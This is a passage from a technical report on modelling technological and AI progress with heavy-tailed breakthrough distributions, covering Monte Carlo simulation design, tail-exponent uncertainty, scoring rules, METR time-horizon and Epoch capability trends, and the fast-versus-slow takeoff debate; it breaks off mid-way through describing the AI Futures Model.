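Farmer and Lafond also considered whether heavy-tailed shocks could explain why the real errors were larger than the simplest model predicted. They simulated random walks with shocks from a Student distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails whose exponent α equals the number of degrees of freedom. They used 3 and 7 degrees of freedom. These shocks raised the errors at short horizons but changed them little at long ones. The real errors were larger than predicted at all horizons, so Farmer and Lafond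 concluded that heavy tails were not the main reason for the mismatch.

Both distributions have a finite variance, so the central limit theorem applies. The sum of τ independent shocks has a standard deviation of K√τ, while the trend contributes μτ. For solar panels, this standard deviation is 1.5 times the trend's contribution after one year, but only about a third of it after 20 years. Correlation at θ = 0.63 raises that third to a little under half. Averaging still works, but in the long run the correlation has the same effect as roughly halving the number of independent years.

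The effect is concentrated at short horizons because K has to be estimated. If errors were divided by the true K, the mean squared error would be the same for all independent shocks with the same variance, heavy-tailed or not. When shocks are heavy-tailed, most six-year records contain no large ones, so the estimated K is usually too small and the next large shock is very large relative to it. At long horizons, misjudging the trend matters most. A large shock during the six years distorts the trend but also raises the estimated K, so the trend error divided by the estimated K stays moderate.

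The mean squared error is therefore a poor way to detect heavy tails with finite variance. The full distribution of errors is better, and it also matched the model at θ = 0.63. But even bell-curve shocks produce heavy-tailed errors here, because dividing the errors by a K estimated from five changes gives a Student distribution with an α of 4. This would make a similar tail in the shocks themselves hard to detect. At horizons of one and two years, where Student shocks have their largest effect, the real errors were somewhat larger than predicted, but chance could explain the difference.

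A bell curve still greatly underestimates the chance of outcomes far from the centre of a forecast. The sum of 20 independent yearly shocks with α = 3 behaves much like a bell curve within about two standard deviations. But the chance that the sum exceeds five standard deviations is about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a bell curve.

### What the cost records cannot rule out

The simulation did not include α below 2, where the variance is infinite and K does not exist. With finite variance, the typical shock to a 20-year average is 4.5 times smaller than in a single year. With α = 1.5 it is about 2.7 times smaller, and with α = 1 it is the same size.

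Farmer and Lafond also did not estimate α from the cost series, and the data would barely have allowed it. The 53 series contain only about 950 yearly changes, so the thousands of forecasts overlap heavily. At AI Impacts' rough rate of 0.1% per trend per year, a sample of this size would contain, on average, about one jump worth more than a century of earlier progress, with a nearly 40% chance of containing none. Even the running example's Pareto distribution, with one breakthrough a year, would produce only about two breakthroughs above 20 units over 950 years.

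*Solow system driven by α-stable Lévy process* (2026) adds infinite-variance shocks to a standard model of economic growth and applies it to Argentina, Colombia and the United States. This model is more accurate than one with bell-curve shocks only when extreme shocks occur. Otherwise, the two models' results match.

The choice of technologies is another problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs showed no statistically significant improvement. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but Way and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of technologies don't improve in cost, and a forecaster can't yet know whether a new one will. Lafond and colleagues say their own, nearly identical data set probably has a strong sample bias. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology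 modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues list biased data selection among the common faults of technology forecasting.

A cost series also begins only after someone has made the product. The transistor series, for example, leaves out the jump from vacuum tubes. If the largest breakthroughs create new products instead of making old ones cheaper, most of them will be missing from cost data. The hindcasts are strong evidence that costs follow steady trends once a technology exists and is improving, but much weaker evidence about when a new capability will first exist.

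### When adding up components smooths progress

Progress can average out across the parts of a technology as well as across years. Suppose a technology has n components, that component i has a share w_i of the total, and that the shocks to all components have the same variance. If they are independent, then

spread of the total / spread of one component = √(w_1² + w_2² + … + w_n²)

For equal shares this is 1/√n. The table shows how far the result depends on the assumptions when there are 100 components.

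| Case, with 100 components | Spread of the total, relative to one component |
|---|---|
| Equal shares, independent shocks | 10% |
| One component has half the total | 50% |
| Equal shares, correlation of 0.2 between every pair | 46% |
| Equal shares, independent, α = 1.5 | about 22% |
| Equal shares, independent, α = 1 | 100% |

The last two rows are for symmetric shocks and show the typical spread because the standard deviation is infinite. In the third row, adding more components hardly reduces the spread, which never falls below 45% however many there are. A shared cause, such as a new manufacturing method that improves every part at once, therefore limits averaging even if no component is important by itself.

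Progress in total cost is also smoother because the total is a sum of component costs. If a component makes up 5% of the cost, a breakthrough that makes it a thousand times cheaper lowers the total by just under 5%. Even if the component's progress is extremely heavy-tailed, it can't lower the total by more than the component's share. This limit doesn't apply to performance measures that are products of their components. If a computer's output is its speed times the number of processors, a thousandfold gain in speed raises output a thousandfold.

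*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a technology whose cost is the sum of its components' costs. The average cost falls as a power of the number of attempts at innovation, with exponent 1/(d*γ), where d* measures how strongly the components depend on one another and γ measures how hard each is to improve. If γ = 1, ten times as many attempts cut the cost to 10% of its earlier level when d* = 1, but only to 46% when d* = 3. Engineers can therefore speed up progress by designing components that don't depend on each other, which also makes the components' improvements more likely to be independent.

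Even if a technology's cost is spread evenly across its components, it may not stay that way. If two components each account for half the cost, and one halves in cost every five years while the other never changes, the unchanging one makes up 94% of the cost after 20 years. Farmer and Lafond describe a similar limit for electricity from coal, where fuel is about 40% of the cost and its price has no long-term downward trend. Doubling the efficiency of power plants, which they call a spectacular improvement, would halve fuel costs. The cost of solar panels typically halves in about seven and a half years.

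Forecasters may also disagree about which parts improve together. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) compare models of two types of electrolyser, the established alkaline type and a newer one with a polymer membrane. If experience with either type lowers the cost of both, membrane electrolysers remain more expensive than Western alkaline ones throughout their scenario. If each type learns only from its own production, membrane electrolysers eventually become cheaper. Both results use the same learning rate of 20% per doubling, and neither requires a breakthrough.

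Averaging fails when a capability needs all its parts, because the capability arrives only when the last part does. Suppose there are ten parts, each with an independent, memoryless wait that averages 10 years. The average of the ten waits has a standard deviation of 3.2 years, but the last part takes 29 years on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The chance that the last part takes more than a century is about 1 in 2,200. If the waits have the same mean but follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, that chance is about 6%.

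Cost records can't show how often this happens, because a product has no unit cost until all its essential parts exist. Its builders may see steady progress on nine of ten parts and still have no way to predict progress on the last one.

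## How is such a simulation built, and where can it mislead?

Exact formulas for arrival times exist only for simple cases, such as a constant rate of breakthroughs. If research effort grows, or if the sizes of breakthroughs and the waits between them both have heavy tails, a forecaster usually has to simulate. A Monte Carlo simulation generates thousands of random histories and counts how many reach the threshold by each date.

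### The algorithm

1. Choose a measure of progress and a threshold b. The running example needs 20 units, and a unit is an average year's progress.
2. Set the rate of breakthroughs as a function of research effort.
3. Draw the wait until the next breakthrough, and draw its size.
4. Add the steady, incremental progress made during the wait. If this alone crosses the threshold, record the date, with no overshoot.
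5. Otherwise add the breakthrough. If the total now exceeds b, record the date and the overshoot. If not, go back to step 3.
6. Repeat the whole history thousands of times.
7. Do the same for a steady model with the same average rate, and compare the two sets of dates.

Each draw starts from a random number U between 0 and 1. An exponential wait with a mean of one year is −ln U, and a Pareto size is m × U^(−1/α). In the running example, where α is 1.5 and m is 1/3, a U of 0.5 gives a breakthrough of 0.53 units, 0.01 gives 7.2 units, and 0.001 gives 33 units, which is enough to deliver the capability at once.

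The easiest way to include growing effort is to draw waits in units of effort and convert them to years. If breakthroughs arrive at rate λ today and the rate grows with effort at g a year, the effort that produces s breakthroughs on average takes

t = ln(1 + gs/λ) / g

years. With one breakthrough a year today and 5% growth, the effort for 20 breakthroughs takes 13.9 years instead of 20. If the modeller counts effort in attempts, the model of Yin and Wang can supply the waits. In that model, the ratio of the wait ahead to the wait so far tends towards a distribution with density 1/(1 + t)², which a computer can draw as 1/U − 1.

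Steady progress makes early arrival less likely. Suppose half of the running example's progress is steady and breakthroughs are half as large as before. The average pace is still 1 unit a year, but the chance of arrival within five years falls from 1.6% to about 0.6%.

Estimating a small probability accurately takes many runs. With 1,000 runs, the standard error on that 1.6% is 0.4 percentage points, and with 100,000 runs it is 0.04. The average overshoot is harder to estimate because its variance is infinite at α = 1.5. Making the error ten times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many runs, instead of the usual 100 times as many. The median overshoot is therefore a better figure to report. *First-passage statistics of random walks* used 100 million simulated flights to trace the tail of the overshoot at α = 0.5.

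The first wait needs care when waits have a heavy tail, because a simulation rarely starts just after a breakthrough. If the last breakthrough came s years ago, and s is longer than the minimum wait, the complete wait is s × U^(−1/α), and the modeller subtracts s to get the remaining wait. Koren and colleagues show that if the date of the last breakthrough is unknown and α is below 1, the first wait follows the same formula as the overshoot of a one-sided Lévy flight, with the age of the field in place of the threshold. At α = 0.5, a 50-year-old field then has a median first wait of 50 years. A program that drew a fresh wait instead, with the median of 0.53 years used earlier, would place the first breakthrough far too early in almost every history.

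Some programs draw a whole year's progress from a Lévy stable distribution instead of drawing breakthroughs one by one. This is safe for one-sided distributions with α below 1. With α between 1 and 2, even the most lopsided stable distribution includes negative values, so simulated progress sometimes goes backwards. *Monte Carlo simulation of uncoupled continuous-time random walks yielding a stochastic solution* (Fulger, Scalas and Germano, 2007) combines stable jumps with heavy-tailed waits between jumps, drawn from the Mittag-Leffler distribution. This takes almost the same computing time as ordinary diffusion, so heavy tails don't need to be left out for speed.

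### Matching the average

The comparison in step 7 is meaningful only if both models progress at the same average rate. If a modeller lowers α from 1.5 to 1.2 and leaves the smallest size at 1/3, the average breakthrough doubles to 2 units. Arrival then comes much earlier, but mostly because the pace has doubled. To keep the average at 1 unit, m has to change with α:

m = (α − 1)/α

which gives 1/6 at α = 1.2.

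Matching the average is impossible when α is 1 or below, because no choice of m makes it finite. The modeller has to match some other quantity, and the forecast depends on which one. The table shows three options for α = 0.5 and a threshold of 20 units.

| What the modeller matches | Breakthroughs per year | Median arrival (years) | Mean arrival (years) | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
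| Median breakthrough of 0.53 units, one a year | 1 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 38% |
| Mean arrival time of 20 years | 0.40 | 17 | 20 | 16% |
| Median progress of 20 units in 20 years | 0.34 | 20 | 24 | 14% |

The first option suits a modeller who has good data on typical breakthroughs. The second isolates the tail's effect on the spread of dates, and it works because the mean arrival time is finite even when the mean jump is not. The third is closest to what a forecaster can observe, the total progress over some past period. Modellers should state which option they used when they publish a result.

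### Level or logarithm

A jump can add to the level of capability or to its logarithm. Suppose the goal is roughly a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, and the trend is one doubling every two years. If one unit is half a doubling, this is the running example, with 20 units to go at one unit a year.

If breakthrough sizes, measured in half-doublings, follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the chance of arrival within five years is 1.6%. If instead the *factor* by which each breakthrough multiplies capability is Pareto, α must be about 2.9 to give the same average pace. The sizes in half-doublings then follow an exponential distribution, and the chance of arrival within five years falls to 0.05%. A modeller could describe either version as "power-law breakthroughs", even though the first gives a chance thirty times as high.

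Heavy-tailed jumps in the logarithm also make the expected level of capability infinite. A jump of x in the natural logarithm multiplies the level by e^x, and by definition the average of e^x is infinite for any heavy-tailed x. This holds for every α and from the first day of the forecast, since a jump could come that day. The arrival dates are unaffected because the threshold is a finite number on the logarithmic scale. But a chart of average capability over time is meaningless, because its height depends on the largest jump the computer happened to draw. According to *Theory of Financial Risk*, a book on modelling market prices, the largest of 10,000 power-law draws with α = 1.5 is typically about 450 times the scale of the distribution. In the running example that is 150 half-doublings, which would multiply capability by more than 10^22.

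### Cutting off the tail

A breakthrough of that size is implausible, so a modeller may set an upper limit C, based on physics or on how much money and equipment exist. With a limit, the variance is finite and the total eventually approaches a bell curve as more terms are added. About 10 terms are generally enough for ordinary variables, according to *Modeling of Financial Data*, but *Cooling gases with Levy flights* reports that a power law with a cutoff typically needs 1,000 or more.

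*Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process* explains the delay by comparing two lengths. The typical spread of the total grows as the square root of the number of jumps, and ordinary averaging takes over once that spread is as large as the largest possible jump. For Pareto sizes with α below 2 and a limit far above m, this happens after about

N = ((2 − α)/α) × (C/m)^α

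jumps, in line with the rule in *Heteroskedastic Lévy flights* that the number is proportional to the cutoff raised to the power α. At α = 1.5, N is about a third of the number of draws it would take, on average, to exceed C once if there were no limit.

| Largest possible breakthrough | Years until ordinary averaging returns (α = 1.5, one breakthrough a year) |
|---|---|
| 5 units | about 20 |
| 20 units | about 150 |
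| 100 units | about 1,700 |
| 500 units | about 19,000 |

For a 20-year forecast, then, a limit of 5 units largely removes the Lévy behaviour, while a limit of 100 leaves it intact. By the same formula, the Lévy behaviour in the capped walk of Ghaemi and colleagues lasts about 100 steps, but the walk ran for 10,000. *Modeling of Financial Data* describes a similar shift in share prices, whose changes are Lévy-shaped in the centre of the distribution up to about 1,000 trading minutes and gradually approach a bell curve over much longer periods.

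The chance of an early arrival is more sensitive to the limit. If no breakthrough can exceed 10 units, an arrival within five years requires two very large ones close together. The limit also removes 18% of average progress, so the modeller has to enlarge the remaining breakthroughs to keep the comparison fair. Even after this correction, the chance of arrival within five years falls from 1.6% to between 0.1% and 0.2%.

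When α is below 1, the limit also determines the average pace, so a modeller who picks a limit for convenience is setting the long-run growth rate too. At α = 0.5, for example, quadrupling the limit roughly doubles the average breakthrough size.

### The tail exponent is poorly known

The Hill estimate of α comes from an average of k logarithms, one for each of the k largest events. For a Pareto tail these logarithms are exponentially distributed, so their average has a relative error of 1/√k, and

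standard error of α ≈ α/√k

With 20 large events and an estimated exponent of 1.5, the standard error is 0.34 and the 95% range is roughly 0.8 to 2.2, which spans all three regimes, from an infinite mean to ordinary averaging. About 35 large events are needed to exclude both 1 and 2. If the power law describes only the top tenth of breakthroughs, the full record must contain about 350 breakthroughs.

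The forecast depends heavily on α. With the median breakthrough fixed at 0.53 units, the chance of arrival within five years is about 0.1% at α = 2.2, 1.6% at α = 1.5 and 17% at α = 0.8. Weighted equally, the three values of α give an average chance of about 6%, nearly four times the chance at the central estimate of 1.5. A simulation that uses only the best estimate of α can therefore greatly understate the chance of early arrival.

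The remedy is to draw α from its range of uncertainty at the start of each run and keep it for the whole run. Drawing a new α for every breakthrough would mix different tails within each run, so the uncertainty about which tail is right would largely average out.

Besides sampling error, the fitted exponent can be biased. *Theory of Financial Risk* warns that a true Lévy distribution looks thinner-tailed than it is over any finite range, so the fitted exponent tends to be too high. This bias fades more slowly as α approaches 2. If the tail has a cutoff, the apparent exponent rises with event size. A modeller should plot the estimate against the number of events used and distrust it if it never settles.

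### Testing against past data

A simulation produces a whole distribution of dates, so a test should score the whole distribution. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. There are two common ones. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability F and a step from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y:

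CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where the term 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 from the outcome onwards and 0 before it. Lower is better in this form. For a steady model that gives a single date, the CRPS is simply the error in years, whereas the logarithmic score would be infinitely bad unless the date was exactly right. The CRPS is unsuitable, however, for forecasts with an infinite mean, such as those with Pareto waits and an α of 1 or below. If a capability has not arrived by the end of the data, the modeller can use the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to its still being absent. Leaving such cases out would favour models that predict early arrival.

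Proper scores work well for the middle of a forecast but poorly for its tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate forecasts with different tails. For example, replacing 0.1% of a thin-tailed forecast with a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8 gives the new forecast the Pareto tail far enough out. But if the thin-tailed forecast was right, the mixture's logarithmic score is worse by at most 0.001 per observation, which is too small a difference to detect with any realistic record of breakthroughs. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) finds that combining several scoring rules doesn't solve the problem, and proposes checking separately whether the forecast probabilities match the outcomes above a high threshold.

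Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid the difficulty by scoring only the k largest observations, each divided by the (k+1)th largest. These ratios depend mainly on α, so the scores can rank forecasts by their tails. With the logarithmic score, the best-scoring α is exactly the Hill estimate. They used the method to rank five Pareto models of injury claims from car accidents. The ranking changed when they split the claims by one characteristic of the policyholder, but not when they split them by another. Technologies probably differ at least as much as groups of drivers do, so pooling their breakthroughs could give an α that is right for none of them. A scoring rule also can't make up for a small sample, such as 20 large events.

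For a fair test, the modeller should fit the simulation to some technologies and score it on others. Splitting each technology's record by date is also useful, but many forecasts from one record share the same few jumps, so they are not independent tests. The modeller should compare the simulation with at least two other models, a Poisson model with equal steps and one with lognormal step sizes, both fitted to the same data and with the same average rate.

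A single case can strongly affect which model the data favour, as suspension bridges show. Korzekwa (2020), writing about AI Impacts' investigation, gives the record span as 176 metres in 1826 and 564 metres in 1929, an average gain of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. If a unit is 3.8 metres, that is a jump of about 130 units. The running example's Pareto distribution gives such a jump roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance within two years. The lognormal with the same mean and median gives it about 1 in a million, and equal steps make it practically impossible. This one bridge would favour the Pareto model over the lognormal by a factor of about 250.

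A test set built from AI Impacts' list of suspected jumps would be biased towards heavy tails, so the modeller should choose technologies without knowing whether they jumped. The size of a jump also depends on the measure used. Measured in doublings, the bridge was worth about 56 years of earlier progress instead of more than 130.

### Published simulations

No published simulation of technological progress or AI timelines seems to draw its breakthroughs from a Lévy stable distribution. The Solow growth model with infinite-variance shocks uses the right kind of distribution, but it describes national economies, not the date of a capability. Lévy flights are also used to search for solutions to optimisation problems. Gutowski's *Lévy flights as an underlying mechanism for global optimization algorithms* uses them to generate trial steps of very different lengths, but it doesn't forecast when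 someone will find a solution.

Existing simulations get their randomness from sources other than breakthroughs. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulate ten scenarios for civilisation over 1,000 years, running each 200 times. Technology grows by a fixed amount every active year, and chance enters through collapses and uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that steady growth may not capture transformations such as artificial general intelligence or new energy sources. Their code is public, and replacing the fixed amount with random breakthroughs would be a small change, although 200 runs would be too few to study rare early arrivals. An online *Monte Carlo analysis* of Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff produces a range of dates by sampling the model's parameters according to Davidson's beliefs. It gives an 89% chance of full economic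 automation before 2100. Sampling parameters this way represents the forecaster's uncertainty, but it does not by itself add random jumps to the process being modelled.

The closest published model is in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022). In this model, a company or government agency invests in research until the potential profit from launching an AGI reaches a threshold. That profit jumps up with breakthroughs and down with backlashes, such as the collapse of British funding after the critical Lighthill Report of 1973. The jumps arrive as a Poisson process and can overshoot the threshold. Gries and Naudé conclude that the investment would be too slow and expensive for most private entrepreneurs.

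Their jump sizes are exponential in both directions, however, so neither tail is heavy. They chose this distribution because it allows an exact solution. If there are no backlashes, their formula for the expected arrival time reduces to

(threshold + average jump) / (rate × average jump)

because an exponential jump overshoots by its own average size. For the running example this gives 21 years, compared with 23.75 for Pareto sizes. The means are fairly close, but the chance of arrival within five years is the 0.05% calculated above for exponential sizes, a thirtieth of the Pareto figure. Replacing the exponential jumps with Pareto ones would sacrifice the exact solution, and the model would then need a simulation like the one described here.

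## Has AI progress come in jumps, and what do current forecasts assume?

Forecasters mainly use two measures of accumulated progress in AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Horizons have grown exponentially, so analysts plot their logarithm. Both measures show faster progress since about 2024, but it is less clear how much of the speedup was a sudden jump and how much was a lasting change of pace.

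### One jump and a steeper trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code. The curves range from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the later data, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

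On three of the measures, two lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning-model line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Progress there may not have sped up because developers haven't focused their recent training on restricted conditions like WeirdML's. But WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

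Several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on each measure, so the jump is not firmly established. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn the second line before the first reasoning models appeared. None of the eight curves allows for repeated random jumps, so the study does not test a Lévy flight against a steady trend.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for estimating the size of the jump. It places 179 models on a single scale using 38 benchmarks, the method behind the ECI. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year after that, or 1.95 times as fast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest non-reasoning model of June 2024 in the paper's list, scores 1.81. The reasoning model o1-mini, from about three months later, scores 2.16. That gap equals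 a year of progress at the earlier pace, so subtracting the three months that had passed leaves a jump of about nine months' progress.

In the running example, where a unit is an average year's progress, the arrival of reasoning models would be a breakthrough of about 0.75 units, and 30% of the Pareto breakthroughs are larger. AI Impacts, by comparison, counted only discontinuities of more than ten years' progress.

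The break in April 2024 came several months before the first reasoning models. If the two fitted lines have to meet, a sudden jump can push the apparent break earlier and make the second line too steep, so this fit can't cleanly distinguish a jump from a faster trend. The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, it would be only 2.6 times as likely to detect one when it was present as when it was absent. Stronger evidence is that several measures sped up at about the same time, although they draw on many of the same models.

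### Task lengths and what they measure

METR's original data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold. Most of the change came earlier, as METR's researchers had already found a possible shift from seven months to four in 2024, which Ho and colleagues note. Going from four months to 3.6 is only 11% faster.

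In August 2025 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He thought the data were also consistent with a one-time gain from OpenAI's o3 model, followed by a return towards the old pace. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so progress has sped up instead of slowing.

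A single model can look like a jump when the measurement is too rough to show whether it was one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the longest time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12 in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, that is nearly nine months of progress. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which could mean anything from almost no progress to more than two years of it at the old rate.

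Measuring progress in time horizons can also create an apparent jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The conversion formula of Ho and colleagues gives GPT-4, in March 2023, a horizon of about 4 minutes and the reasoning model o1 a horizon of about 45 minutes. The best models thus crossed the easy range around the time of the apparent jump. This can't be the whole explanation, because progress on the mathematics index also sped up, and that index does not use task lengths.

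Trends in time horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error matters for forecasts of arrival dates, because they use a particular horizon as the threshold.

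There is also a gap between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 18 months at the current pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, horizons on real work are growing more slowly than horizons on benchmarks, and the delay is longer for more distant thresholds.

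### A Lévy step or a change of rate?

A steeper trend changes the pace of all later progress, which a giant step in a Lévy flight does not, and it matters more for most forecasts. Suppose the running example has 20 units to go at a steady 1 unit a year, and something changes today.

| Change today | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Jump of 0.75 units | 19.25 |
| Pace doubles | 10 |
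| Jump of 0.75 units and pace doubles | 9.6 |
| Jump of 0.75 units and pace triples | 6.4 |

The jump saves nine months however distant the threshold is, while the faster pace saves more time for more distant thresholds. If the pace increased two- to threefold, as Epoch AI estimates, the increase contributes more than the jump after four and a half to nine months. A jump would have to be worth 10 units to bring arrival forward as much as doubling the pace does, and only 1 in 164 of the Pareto breakthroughs is that large. The events of 2024 are best described as a change of pace with a modest jump at the start.

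A forecaster could make such changes random. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of the AI Futures Model, asks in the AI Futures Project's account of it whether new paradigms should enter as a yearly chance of a new slope. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the pace permanently doubles, and this can happen more than once. The median arrival in the running example then falls from 20 years to about 13, with a 20% chance of arrival within 10 years and 0.6% within five. With Pareto jumps and no change of pace, the median was 23.9 years and the two chances were 5.4% and 1.6%. Random slopes mostly affect the middle of the forecast because a faster pace needs time to take effect, whereas a giant jump works at once. (The comparison does not hold average progress fixed, since the pace here can only rise.)

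The same question has arisen over Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up research there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the assessment found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That baseline period came after the first acceleration.

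Mowshowitz says the public models alone would support a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but that the results of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The forum user dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's chart, agrees in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump alone doesn't fit. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. Outsiders can't take the analysis much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

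In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raises another possibility, that a single strong result came from an unusually large increase in training compute that can't continue. Progress would then be slower than usual until compute was back on its long-run trend, and the forecast for a distant capability would hardly change. The pace in the year or so after a jump is therefore better evidence of what happened than the jump itself. An unchanged pace suggests a Lévy step, a faster pace suggests a change in the rate of progress, and a slower pace suggests a temporary boost.

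Past forecasting errors are weak evidence that the rate of AI progress has changed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected too little. If breakthrough sizes are heavy-tailed, people who knew the true average pace would more often expect too much, since two runs in three lag behind the average at α = 1.5. But all these forecasts cover the same 18 months, so they amount to little more than one observation.

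### Where algorithmic gains come from

AI models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. Ho and colleagues separate the two with a simple equation:

C = k ln F + a

Here C is a model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, and a measures the quality of its algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that share the same training recipe gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, a increased by 0.297 per year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. With compute held fixed, better algorithms would have produced a little over half of the yearly gain in capability.

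The estimate is very uncertain. It relies on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50 depending on the family used.

By the same equation, the nine-month jump in 2024 was equivalent to using nearly five times as much training compute. One change in method thus contributed almost as much as a typical year of algorithmic progress. This may overstate the effect of that change, because within the same few months developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer when answering.

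A single invention can look like years of steady algorithmic progress if its advantage grows with compute, so a smooth record of gains doesn't show that many small ideas produced them. Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one at today's scale, and its advantage grows as the square root of compute. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the advantage is twentyfold. A search for sudden jumps would miss most of this gain. Ho and colleagues lack the data to test whether gains depend on scale in this way, so they assume no such dependence.

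If a few inventions of this kind supply most of the gains, breakthroughs are much more unequal than they appear in the record. The forecast would also depend more on continued growth in compute, since the gains would stop growing when compute did.

### Sudden thresholds, gradual progress and missing insights

The dispute over whether AI will advance suddenly predates these measurements. The AI Futures Project cites two examples of qualitative arguments, Eliezer Yudkowsky's for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and Paul Christiano's for a slow one in *Takeoff speeds*. Takeoff here means the transition from AI that can do most human research to AI far more capable than any human.

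Christiano argues that valuable technologies usually take a lot of work, and attract more workers the more valuable they promise to be. A large industry should therefore have already found most of the ideas that take little work and have enormous effects. The first version of something new also tends to be poor. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had little practical use, and aviation changed the world only after decades of investment. On this view, AI that transforms the economy will come after slightly worse AI that has already changed it a great deal.

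Yudkowsky thinks a small group can sometimes do the decisive work, and that adding people beyond about 50 core researchers often doesn't help. Some capabilities have no earlier version that does much of the same job. Humans can do particle physics although nothing in their evolution required it, so general intelligence may bring many abilities at once. People who share this view add that the power of the first nuclear weapons depended on physics, not on the past trend in explosives, and that the physics of intelligence likewise doesn't depend on how gradually earlier technologies spread.

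Defenders of gradual progress reply that nuclear weapons used a new physical process, while today's AI looks like a larger version of earlier AI. They would start from the rate of jumps across all technologies, perhaps 1 in 20, and raise it only if they had a specific reason to think AI is different. The main disagreement is whether general intelligence is current methods at greater scale or a distinct kind of thing, in which case the history of ships and bridges would be irrelevant.

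Measured AI capabilities have risen quickly since 2024, but without a jump anywhere near as large as the one nuclear weapons brought, which favours Christiano's view of the inputs. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because steady progress can still have sudden effects, as it did with the first transatlantic flight. For example, an AI system that does 95% of a research project may still need a human team, while a slightly better one may not.

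Others think that current methods lack at least one essential insight. Kokotajlo finds two candidates plausible: learning continually from experience after training, and learning from as little data as humans do. He suspects that AI could largely automate AI research without either, and would then find both soon afterwards. If he is wrong, the forecast depends on a single breakthrough of unknown difficulty, and the models with a falling hazard suit that case better than an extrapolated trend.

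### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model forecasts a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of the leading company's programmers. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace its human researchers as well. In outline, the model works as follows:

1. It projects the leading company's computing power and research staff.
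2. It combines human work, AI work and computing power for experiments into total research effort. Each further gain in software takes more effort than the last.
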